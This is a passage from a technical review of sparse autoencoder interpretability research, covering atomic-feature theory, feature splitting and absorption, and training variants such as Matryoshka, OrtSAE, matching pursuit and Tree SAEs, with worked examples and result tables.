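But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate two components that explain almost the same amount of variance. Clustering would have been a harder test, because cluster centres could also recur across data sets without being atoms. Peng and colleagues ran k-means clustering on the same embeddings, with up to 131,072 clusters, but they compared only how common its clusters were. The clusters became steadily smaller as their number grew, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added rarer ones. That is better evidence against pure splitting than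 the PCA comparison is.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an abstract on the ICML site that appears to describe an earlier version of the work, lists agreement between different embedding models as a further prediction. In the October paper, this is a more speculative extension. The largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries have about 11,000 latents, or 8% of each, with matching activation patterns (a correlation of at least 0.7). Examples include trade tariffs, half-angle identities in trigonometry, and plants of the milkvetch genus. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models might share the same atoms $z$ and differ only in the directions $A$, but an 8% overlap is far from establishing this.

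### The parent latent that returns

Feature splitting is the most obvious problem for the theory. If "starts with a" is an atom, a larger dictionary should still have a latent for it. A third theorem covers families with one parent atom and two child atoms, where the parent is active whenever either child is. A large enough SAE should have a separate latent for each member of a common family, so a parent that disappears through splitting should reappear as the dictionary grows.

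Peng and colleagues checked this with words labelled by their first one or two letters, cities labelled by country and continent, and species labelled from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that identified it best on half the data, then scored them on the other half using F1, which combines precision and recall. The average score at every level of all three hierarchies was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

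A good detector is easier to find in a larger dictionary because there are more latents to choose from. The continent results also depended on how the input was worded. No dictionary reliably identified the continent from a city name alone, so the researchers embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in".

The Gemini dictionaries provide a detailed case for words beginning with "a". The table shows the share of held-out words with each prefix on which a latent is active:

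| Dictionary | Best latent for | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents | "a" | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 latents | "a" | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| | "ab" | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| | "as" | 0% | 3% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 latents | "a" | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| | "ab" | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | "ah" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
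| | "as" | 0% | 3% | 0% | 77% |

In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent covers the whole family. With 2,048, the "a" latent doesn't activate on most words that have a more specific latent, much as the "starts with S" latent in Gemma 2 2B didn't activate on "short". With 131,072, the general latent reappears alongside the specific ones. Anyone who compared only the two smaller dictionaries would wrongly conclude that the "a" latent had split permanently.

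However, the dip disappears when the smaller dictionaries are allowed 128 latents per text, like the largest one, instead of 32. Peng and colleagues conclude that this kind of splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too tightly. If so, the parent may have returned in the original series more because of the higher limit than because of the larger dictionary.

By counting how often latents are active together, the researchers found many other hierarchies in the largest Gemini dictionary, with 114,762 parent-child pairs in total. Some pairs form chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns, or music to jazz to John Coltrane. Among other requirements, the parent must be active on at least about 70% of the texts that activate the child, so a child can sometimes be active without its parent.

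### Molecules

Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule. Their example is a family with three perpendicular atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every text about a cat contains "pet" and "cat" at strength 1, and likewise for dogs. The best dictionary depends on how many latents the family gets:

| Latents | Directions before scaling to length one | Active on a cat | Squared error on a cat |
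|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

With one latent, it is active on every pet, so it looks like the parent feature. With two latents, neither is active on every pet, which is feature splitting. With three, the parent has its own latent again.

But the third latent does not help here, because the two-latent dictionary already reconstructs every text perfectly, with one active latent instead of two. The atoms have an advantage only if the strengths vary. When "pet" has strength 1 and "cat" has 0.2, the "pet + cat" latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.32, while separate latents leave none. The third theorem assumes this variation, so its conclusion that the parent returns depends on it.

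The researchers looked for molecules in real SAEs by treating the latents of the largest Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and writing smaller dictionaries' directions as combinations of them. The 512-latent dictionary's "a" latent is mostly the large dictionary's "a" (a weight of 0.91), with small amounts of "as", "ab" and others. The 2,048-latent dictionary's "ab" latent combines "ab" (0.85) with "a" (0.36). If "a" and "ab" are nearly perpendicular, the smaller dictionary's "ab" latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to the large dictionary's, so the two would count as the same latent under the 0.7 rule. Some of the persistent 70% may therefore be molecules in the smaller dictionary and purer latents in the larger one.

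One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary is a different kind of molecule, which responds to the word "transform" in unrelated senses. Its five largest components are the general idea of transforming something, the *Transformers* franchise, the broader concept of change, electrical transformers, and sequences of mathematical transformations. A question about Autobots activates this latent, but of the five component latents it activates only the one for the franchise.

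The full decomposition uses 17 latents and reaches a cosine similarity of 0.975, which means it explains about 95% of the squared length. Seventeen directions chosen from 131,072 random ones would explain only about a tenth, so the two dictionaries are closely related. But the illustration leaves out twelve components, some of which are negative, and their meaning is less clear than the example suggests.

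### Which dictionary holds the parts

Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to break the latents of a large dictionary into a small set of shared directions. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, breaking the latents of small dictionaries into those of a large one. As with "science" and the scientists, we can't tell from a good reconstruction which dictionary's latents are the parts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the atomic theory, a medium-sized dictionary with too few active latents is full of parent-child molecules. A meta-SAE trained on it could find the parents, because many molecules share them. On this reading, the GPT-2 latent for Einstein combines broad atoms such as "German" and "science" with an atom for Einstein himself, which would be the part the meta-latents leave unexplained. A dictionary with enough latents, and enough of them active, would then have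 a separate latent for each atom. The disagreement is over whether such a dictionary exists for GPT-2.

The theory predicts that once a dictionary has separated its molecules, its directions should have less in common, because atoms need not resemble each other, and a meta-SAE should explain much less of them. Bussmann and colleagues found the opposite trend for Gemma 2 2B, where the explained share rose as dictionaries grew to 36,864 latents, but molecules might still be common at those sizes. One hint of a reversal in larger dictionaries is that, among the Gemini latents for "a" prefixes, the median cosine similarity between directions fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. The number of active latents also doubled between those two dictionaries, so sparsity could again be responsible.

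Researchers could also check whether the supposed parts vary in strength independently. If the "German" component's fraction of the Einstein latent varies between texts, a single latent leaves a reconstruction error that two latents would remove. If the fraction is constant, researchers cannot tell from reconstruction whether the parts are separate.

Causal evidence would also help, but the vectors in these experiments are the embedding models' final outputs, so there are no later layers to examine. A causal test would need SAEs trained on a model's intermediate activations.

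Curved features are a harder case for the theory. Twelve directions for the months cannot all lie in one plane, because any three directions in a plane can be combined to cancel out. Peng and colleagues suggest that the ring of months can come from the latents' activation strengths instead. They took twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini dictionary, ignored their directions, and applied PCA to their strengths on all 366 dates. The dates still formed a curve. This shows that atoms and rings are compatible, but the researchers picked the latents by inspection, and the result does not show that the model itself represents the calendar with twelve units.

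### Why the two theories disagree about growth

According to Dorrell's analysis in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, an unlimited dictionary can end up with one latent per data point, and a parent and child cannot coexist at an optimum. Peng and colleagues predict a finite list that includes both. Both sets of theorems can be correct because they start from different assumptions:

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
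|---|---|---|
| Data | Any set of activation vectors | Exact sums of a few atoms with freely varying strengths |
| Cost of activity | Total strength (L1) | None up to $K$ active latents; more are not allowed |
| Limit on directions | Length one | Length one, and no $2K$ of them nearly cancel |
| Dictionary size | Any, including one latent per data point | No more than the number of atoms |

The penalty on activity matters most for compounds. The L1 loss includes this penalty, but the loss in the recovery principle measures only reconstruction error, so an SAE that is allowed $K$ latents gains nothing by using fewer. Once it has all the atoms, its error is zero and more latents cannot reduce it. If the limit is below $K$, or the activations contain anything other than atoms, more latents can still lower the error.

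The same difference explains the disagreement about hierarchies. Without a penalty on strength, an SAE gains nothing by shifting some of the "dog" direction into the "labrador" latent. The shift can even do harm, because under Peng and colleagues' assumptions "labrador" is sometimes stronger than "dog", and the "dog" latent would then need a negative strength to compensate.

Finally, the isometry condition excludes the one-latent-per-point dictionary. Two directions with cosine similarity $c$ limit $\gamma$ to at most $\sqrt{1 - c}$, which is 0.1 when $c$ is 0.99. As latents are packed closer together to cover every data point, $\gamma$ falls towards zero. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce a minimum $\gamma$. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions, and that their simple encoders may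 be unable to find the ideal sparse description even when the dictionary is right. An SAE could therefore grow past the number of atoms, and the recovery principle does not cover what it would learn.

Dorrell finds that features are stable if switching one off leaves the others free to vary over their full range, which is close to what the recovery principle assumes. Atoms that occur independently are therefore a plausible outcome under either theory for a dictionary of limited size.

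### Finding the right sparsity, and testing other models

The theory needs an SAE with roughly the right number of active latents per input (its L0), and nobody knows that number for a real model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show how sensitive the learned features can be to L0. Their smallest toy network had five perpendicular features, with an average of two active per input. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly, but one with an L0 of 1.8 began mixing correlated features, even though its training started from the correct solution.

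In a larger toy network with an L0 of 11, a trained SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true features under the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

They propose choosing L0 by the average cosine similarity between decoder directions, which in toy networks is lowest at the correct L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rises sharply below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers that use only a few latents also perform best near that L0, across more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching experiments have an L0 of 35 to 44, so some of their splitting and compounds may come from excessive sparsity. However, GPT-2 Small is a smaller model, and its correct L0 could be lower.

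There may be no single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some Gemma latents and too low for others. The embedding SAEs have a similar problem, because TopK allows the same number of latents for a one-word input as for a long passage. If 128 is still too few for long passages, the largest dictionary's latents, which stand in for atoms, would also be molecules.

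Peng and colleagues call residual streams the natural next test. Existing results suggest that agreement there will depend on the layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 and found that latents that recur across seeds are more common in deeper layers. Recurring latents were also much more likely than others to have a match in the next layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), a study of networks trained on chemical structures, compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that the share of matching latents varied with depth. In early layers, more than 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents had a match in the larger one at a cosine similarity above 0.9, a much stricter threshold than 0.7.

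These results suggest that persistence isn't limited to text embeddings, but neither study tests the whole atomic theory. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published reply to the theory or independent replication of its tests.

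## Training dictionaries for simpler or nested latents

Compound latents lower the ordinary training loss, so several groups have changed the loss or the encoder. Some of these changes are meant to make each latent simpler, and others are meant to keep broad latents alongside narrow ones as the dictionary grows.

### Training an SAE against a meta-SAE

Leask and colleagues train their meta-SAE on a finished SAE, so it can reveal shared parts but cannot change them. Levinson trains the two together and penalises the main SAE when the meta-SAE can easily rebuild its decoder directions. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the penalty for latent $i$ and the main SAE's loss are

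$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual loss and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $\sigma^2$ (unrelated to the encoder function $\sigma$) sets how quickly the penalty fades as the meta-SAE's error grows. For a direction of length one, the penalty takes these values:

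| Squared error of the meta-SAE | $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nearly rebuilt) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 (hardly rebuilt) | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

Training alternates between the main SAE and the meta-SAE. For 10 steps, the main SAE trains on activations while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty pushes each decoder direction away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. For the next 5 steps, the meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the updated directions. Because this cycle repeats, moving a decoder direction lowers the penalty only briefly if the meta-SAE can soon learn to reconstruct the new one.

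The push on a latent is proportional to the length of the error times $p_i$. It is therefore zero for a direction that the meta-SAE copies exactly, where the penalty is highest, and strongest at a squared error of $\sigma^2/2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the penalty mainly pushes on latents that the meta-SAE half rebuilds.

### Results on GPT-2 large

Levinson trained an SAE on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an average of 64 active per token. The meta-SAE had 1,800 meta-latents and used an average of 8 per direction. The baseline was the same SAE without a meta-SAE or penalty.

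One measure of success was how often latents are active together. If latents $i$ and $j$ are active on shares $q_i$ and $q_j$ of tokens, and both are active on a share $q_{ij}$, their phi coefficient is

$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij} - q_i q_j}{\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)\,q_j(1-q_j)}}$$

This measure is zero for independent latents. Levinson averages its absolute value over about 209 million pairs. The other measure is an interpretability score. A language model reads a description of a latent and two examples of text, one altered, and tries to pick the unaltered one. The score is 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance.

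| | Baseline | Joint training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute phi | 0.00227 | 0.00210 | −7.5% |
| Interpretability score | 0.230 | 0.248 | +7.6% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 0.106 | +9.3% |

Substituting the baseline's reconstructions for the real activations raises GPT-2's prediction loss by 2.5%. With joint training, the increase is 3.1%.

Joint training produces a statistically clear but small gain in interpretability. Levinson matched latents across the two SAEs by decoder direction, and the jointly trained latent scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. The average gain was 0.0175, while the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.31, calculated from the reported test statistic.

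The fall in co-occurrence depends heavily on which baseline is used. To show that chance could not explain the fall, Levinson trained four more ordinary SAEs, whose average absolute phi was 0.00215 with a spread of 0.00001. But the original baseline's was 0.00227, far outside that range, and Levinson does not explain why. Joint training lowered co-occurrence by only about 2% relative to the four additional SAEs.

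Levinson also chose the reported settings as the best of nine, largely on co-occurrence. Each cell below gives the change in average absolute phi, followed by the change in reconstruction error:

| Penalty strength $\lambda_2$ | $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9%, +2.0% | −3.8%, +3.5% | −3.5%, +1.8% |
| 0.3 | −1.5%, +5.5% | −7.5%, +9.3% | −4.4%, +5.7% |
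| 1.0 | +3.8%, +13.1% | +2.8%, +19.6% | +2.6%, +13.5% |

According to the paper's discussion, the effect "scales monotonically" with $\lambda_2$, but in the table co-occurrence rises above the baseline in all three runs at the strongest setting. This may be because, as Levinson suggests elsewhere, a strong penalty forces directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

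The paper's main example is the word "too". The baseline has one latent for both "it was too hot" and "me too", whereas the jointly trained SAE sensibly splits these unrelated meanings into a latent for excess and another for "also". The original latent has an interpretability score of 0.727, compared with 0.681 for the excess latent and 0.174 for the "also" latent. So although the "also" latent looks simpler, its description is a poor guide to when it is active.

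A second test, on Gemma 2 9B, gave a clearer example. One latent for baking (0.548) and two for web tracking (0.345 and 0.541) replaced the baseline's latent for "cookies" (0.493). The average interpretability score rose by 8.6% on a sample of about 1,000 latents, but the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed, and Levinson had not trained these SAEs to convergence.

### Is a latent atomic if a meta-SAE cannot rebuild it?

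The penalty targets latents whose directions resemble combinations of shared directions, and some of these latents may be simple. A meta-SAE with 1,800 entries stores directions that help to rebuild many latents. If one of these directions represents science, a latent that represents only science is very easy to rebuild and gets nearly the maximum penalty. For instance, the broad "talk" latent had a single part in the meta-SAE that Bart and colleagues trained on eight dictionaries.

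A compound latent can also escape the penalty if it blends two features that no other latent includes. Storing either feature would do little to reduce the meta-SAE's total error, so the meta-SAE reconstructs the blend badly and the penalty is low.

Low co-occurrence is not a reliable sign of atomic latents either. In the coloured-shapes example, the six simple latents have an average absolute phi of 0.2. Colours are independent of shapes, but two colours never occur together, and neither do two shapes, so those pairs have a phi of −0.5. The nine compound latents are all mutually exclusive, and every pair has a phi of −0.125. Their average absolute phi is therefore only 0.125, which makes the compound dictionary look better by this measure.

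Levinson's results are therefore better evidence that the penalty makes latents more independent than that it makes them atomic. A stronger test, which the paper does not include, would apply joint training to a toy network with known features and check whether the SAE recovers them.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues take a different approach, which is to make part of the dictionary work without the rest. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation several times, using more of the list each time. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of nested sizes, the loss is

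$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ helps to revive dead latents. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents take part in all five reconstructions, so they have to cover as much as possible by themselves. The last 34,816 take part only in the largest and can specialise.

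The "dog" and "labrador" features show why this discourages absorption, in which a specific latent encodes a general feature in some cases where the general latent should fire. Suppose the two features are perpendicular and have strength 1, with the "dog" latent in the inner group and the "labrador" latent in the outer one. On a labrador, an SAE with both latents active reconstructs the full vector perfectly, and the inner group alone leaves a squared error of 1. If the "labrador" latent absorbs the dog direction and the "dog" latent becomes inactive, the full reconstruction is still perfect and uses one fewer latent. But the inner group then contributes nothing, which raises its squared error to 2. The inner group's loss therefore penalizes absorption, while the ordinary loss does not.

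This protection works only when the two latents are in different groups. If they are in the same group, every nested reconstruction includes either both or neither, so absorption lets one fewer latent fire without making any reconstruction worse.

The benefits on Gemma are large. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same size and an L0 of 40, using the first-letter spelling task to measure absorption and splitting:

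| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Decoder directions were also less similar to each other, which fits with a meta-SAE explaining less of their variance (42% instead of 55%). But 42% is still a good deal of shared structure, so the method seems to reduce composition without eliminating it.

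In SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, nesting preserves a general latent for female words. An SAE with 300 latents has one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent is inactive on "Lily", which has its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents has specific latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a general one that is active on both names.

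Matryoshka SAEs also did better at removing unwanted associations. In one test, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are linked, then delete the latents for gender and check whether the classifier improves. But on models that play chess and Othello, for which researchers know many of the features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did slightly worse at high L0. Nesting also increased training time by about 50%.

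### The cost of small inner groups

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the small inner groups are prone to hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features and one latent. Feature 1 is active on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 is active on a fifth of those and never by itself. A faithful latent would represent feature 1 alone. However, the trained latent's cosine similarity to feature 2 is about a quarter of its similarity to feature 1. A direct calculation gives almost the same answer. Ignoring the bias, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of

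$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

which contains 0.24 of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1. A stronger L1 penalty does not help, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so including it does not make the latent active more often.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training, and check how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones. They subtract the movement that random directions would show. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, though still present at 65,536. The innermost group of the Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging is severe.

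Widening the inner group reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the weight of each nested reconstruction can balance the two better but eliminates neither. This also makes the 42% figure harder to interpret, because a broad inner latent could be hard for a meta-SAE to decompose and still contain a mixture of correlated features.

Nesting does not make the dictionary unique either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee that the same useful features will recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

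### Pushing directions apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, keep the ordinary dictionary but penalise latents with similar decoder directions. Comparing all pairs would be slow, so at each step they divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192 and compare only latents in the same chunk. With $C(i)$ as latent $i$'s chunk, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\max_{j \in C(i),\; j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right)^2$$

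The method assumes that similar directions are a sign of compounds or absorption. This is true of the coloured shapes, where "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each of the nine compounds has a penalty of 0.25, while the six simple latents have none. But if a network has indivisible features for Monday and Tuesday with similar directions, the penalty pushes these apart too.

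Korznikov and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations explained | 84.3% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Average similarity to the nearest latent | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Decoder variance a meta-SAE explains | 49.0% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| Absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |

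OrtSAE gives up little accuracy and takes less extra computation than nesting. Its meta-SAE result follows partly from its training penalty, because directions that have less in common are harder to rebuild from a small shared set. The absorption test depends less on the penalty. OrtSAE's absorption rate is less than half that of BatchTopK but six times that of the Matryoshka SAE, even though OrtSAE's directions are closer to perpendicular. The ranking is the same on Llama 3 8B. Separating decoder directions therefore does not ensure that a general latent is active wherever it should be.

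One example from the paper resembles the meta-SAE decompositions. A BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" is almost exactly the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and another for royal titles. The researchers selected such examples for a cosine similarity above 0.95, so these examples do not show how often a BatchTopK latent splits this neatly.

In *C²R*, Jin and colleagues object that a uniform penalty on directions can damage rare features. Their penalty depends on how similar latents are and how strongly the similar ones are active. They report that using both penalties together improves results further.

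### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder scores every latent against the same activation vector. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one after another. At each step it picks the latent that best matches what is still unexplained and subtracts that latent's contribution:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = \mathbf{r}_t - (\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad \mathbf{r}_0 = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}$$

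Suppose that $\mathbf{x} = (4.8, 3.4)$, the bias is zero and the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.96, 0.28)$. The scores are 4.8, 3.4 and 5.56. An encoder that keeps the top two uses $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(1, 0)$, which point in almost the same direction, so it overshoots and has a squared error of about 32. Matching pursuit also starts with $(0.96, 0.28)$, but this leaves a residual of $(-0.54, 1.84)$, so it chooses $(0, 1)$ next and has a final squared error of 0.29.

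Matching pursuit assumes that features at different levels of a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", are perpendicular, while features at the same level, such as "dog" and "cat", may overlap. Costa and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs kept the hierarchy but made siblings less similar than they really were. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the similarity between siblings, unless the siblings were very similar.

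On four vision models, matching pursuit also reconstructed activations better than other SAEs at the same sparsity, but better reconstruction does not imply simpler latents. If a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", the compound scores 1.41 on a blue square and the simple latents score 1 each, so matching pursuit picks the compound, which leaves no residual. Costa and colleagues do not claim that the method is a better SAE in general, and they warn that it may work poorly on data without a hierarchy.

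A later comparison on GPT-2 Small, in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), supports that caution. Matching pursuit reconstructed activations best of the methods tested, but it did worse than plain TopK on splitting and absorption, and its latents were less interpretable.

### Giving each latent a parent

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the dictionary itself. Their Tree SAE has two or four layers of latents. A latent may have a parent in an earlier layer, and it can be active only when that parent is active:

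$$f_i^*(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_i(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if latent } i \text{ has no parent or its parent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first layer must reconstruct the activation alone, the first two layers must reconstruct it together, and so on. During training, the method periodically gives dead latents new parents, favouring parents that are often active or leave large errors.

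Cao and colleagues also argue that earlier work identified hierarchies too loosely. Researchers often treat one latent as another's parent if it is active whenever the child is. By that rule, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" is the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it is weakly active on political words. Cao and colleagues add the requirement that both latents' decoder directions be among the five that best match a linear probe trained to detect the child's concept.

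Among SAEs with about 24,000 latents trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had many more parent-child pairs that passed both tests than Matryoshka, TopK or matching-pursuit SAEs. They roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, were slightly worse on composition, and reconstructed activations better. Part of the advantage in parent-child pairs comes from the architecture, which guarantees that a parent is active whenever its child is. The direction test is more informative because the architecture does not guarantee that pairs pass it, and some pairs in the tree fail.

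A Tree SAE allows each latent only one parent. But "blue square" has two natural parents, and stitching revealed many narrow latents that are related to several latents in the smaller dictionary. In a Tree SAE, such a latent can be active only when its assigned parent is. The rigid structure also leaves many latents dead, which Cao and colleagues consider a limitation of the design rather than of how they assign parents.

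### Whether the choice of size remains

All five methods need a dictionary size, and most of them add further settings:

| Method | Dictionary size in the main experiment | Settings to choose as well |
|---|---|---|
| Joint meta-SAE | 20,480 | Number of meta-latents; strength and width of the penalty |
| Matryoshka | 65,536 | Number, sizes and weights of the groups |
| OrtSAE | 65,536 | Strength of the penalty; number of chunks |
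| Matching pursuit | 25 times the activation's dimensions | Number of steps |
| Tree SAE | About 24,000 | Number and sizes of the layers |

Each step of matching pursuit lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged. A researcher can therefore vary the number of active latents after training, or stop when the error is small enough. This changes L0 but not the size of the dictionary.

Matryoshka SAEs do the most to make total dictionary size less important. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, results on most tests improved or stayed stable, while those of other SAEs often got worse. A researcher can therefore choose a large dictionary with less risk of losing the broad latents, and use the inner groups as smaller dictionaries.

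The sizes of the groups affect which latents are broad. Bussmann and colleagues found that, compared with five groups, three gave better predictions but more absorption, while ten gave slightly less absorption but worse predictions and less interpretable latents. Giving larger groups more weight also improved predictions but increased absorption. They conclude that the exact number of groups is not critical and that five is a reasonable compromise. None of these experiments identified group sizes that follow from the network itself.

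If a network has a finite list of atomic features, a large enough dictionary might not need nesting. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* implies that ordinary SAEs recover more of a stable set of features as they grow. Researchers could test this by training ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs at several sizes, with enough active latents, and checking whether their broad latents converge. If they don't, the broad latents in a nested dictionary partly reflect where the researcher put the boundaries.

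## What to use in place of canonical units

Researchers who accept that SAEs do not produce canonical units can relax one or more of the three requirements, or look for another kind of unit. The main proposals treat the requirements differently:

| Proposal | Unique | Complete | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a dictionary for each task | Dropped | Only for the task's concepts | Dropped |
| Use several levels of description | Dropped | Not required of any one level | Relative to the level |
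| Treat features as results of computation | Left open | Dropped for lists of features | Doubted |
| Decompose the weights | Sought | Sought | Sought |
| Use subspaces or manifolds | Sought | Sought | Kept, but a unit can have several dimensions |
| Use SAEs to discover concepts | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Those who still expect a canonical list can follow the atomic theory instead and train larger dictionaries with enough active latents.

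### A dictionary for each task

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, such as probing (detecting a concept from a model's activations), steering the model or removing knowledge from it. A researcher would try SAEs of several sizes and keep the one that works best. The dictionary then has to cover only the concepts that matter for the task, and the researcher doesn't have to decide whether its latents are atomic. They acknowledge that stitching and meta-SAEs do not show which size a given task needs.

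Their probing results fit this advice. They trained classifiers that could each use only one latent on eight labelled datasets, with tasks such as identifying the sentiment of an Amazon review or the language of a text. Such a classifier does well if a single latent matches the concept. The effect of dictionary size was "complex and dataset dependent", and no size was consistently best. One possible reason is that larger dictionaries split broad concepts across several latents but also add latents for rare concepts that smaller dictionaries miss.

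They also tested concept removal, using a benchmark called Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). The benchmark starts with one linear probe for each class in a dataset, for example one for each of several professions. It then scores how relevant each latent $l$ is to each class $c$:

$$I_{l,c} = \left(\bar{f}_{l,\,c} - \bar{f}_{l,\,\text{other}}\right)\left(\mathbf{d}_l \cdot \mathbf{p}_c\right)$$

The first factor is how much more strongly the latent activates on texts of that class than on others. The second is the dot product of its decoder direction with the probe's direction. Removing the most relevant latents for one class should lower the accuracy of that class's probe without affecting the others. If removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5, the difference is 0.20. The TPP score is the average of such differences.

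Leask and colleagues removed up to 50 latents on two datasets and found that the score generally fell as the dictionary grew, though not at every step. If a higher score is better, as is usual, this favours small dictionaries. But their printed formula subtracts accuracies instead of losses of accuracy, so taken literally, a lower score would mean cleaner removal. The fixed number of removed latents could also matter, because if a large dictionary spreads a concept over hundreds of latents, removing 50 leaves most of the concept in place.

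A later audit makes this result hard to use at all. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. One check scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, which gives the smallest difference between two scores that a researcher can trust:

| Metric | Latents used | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
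|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
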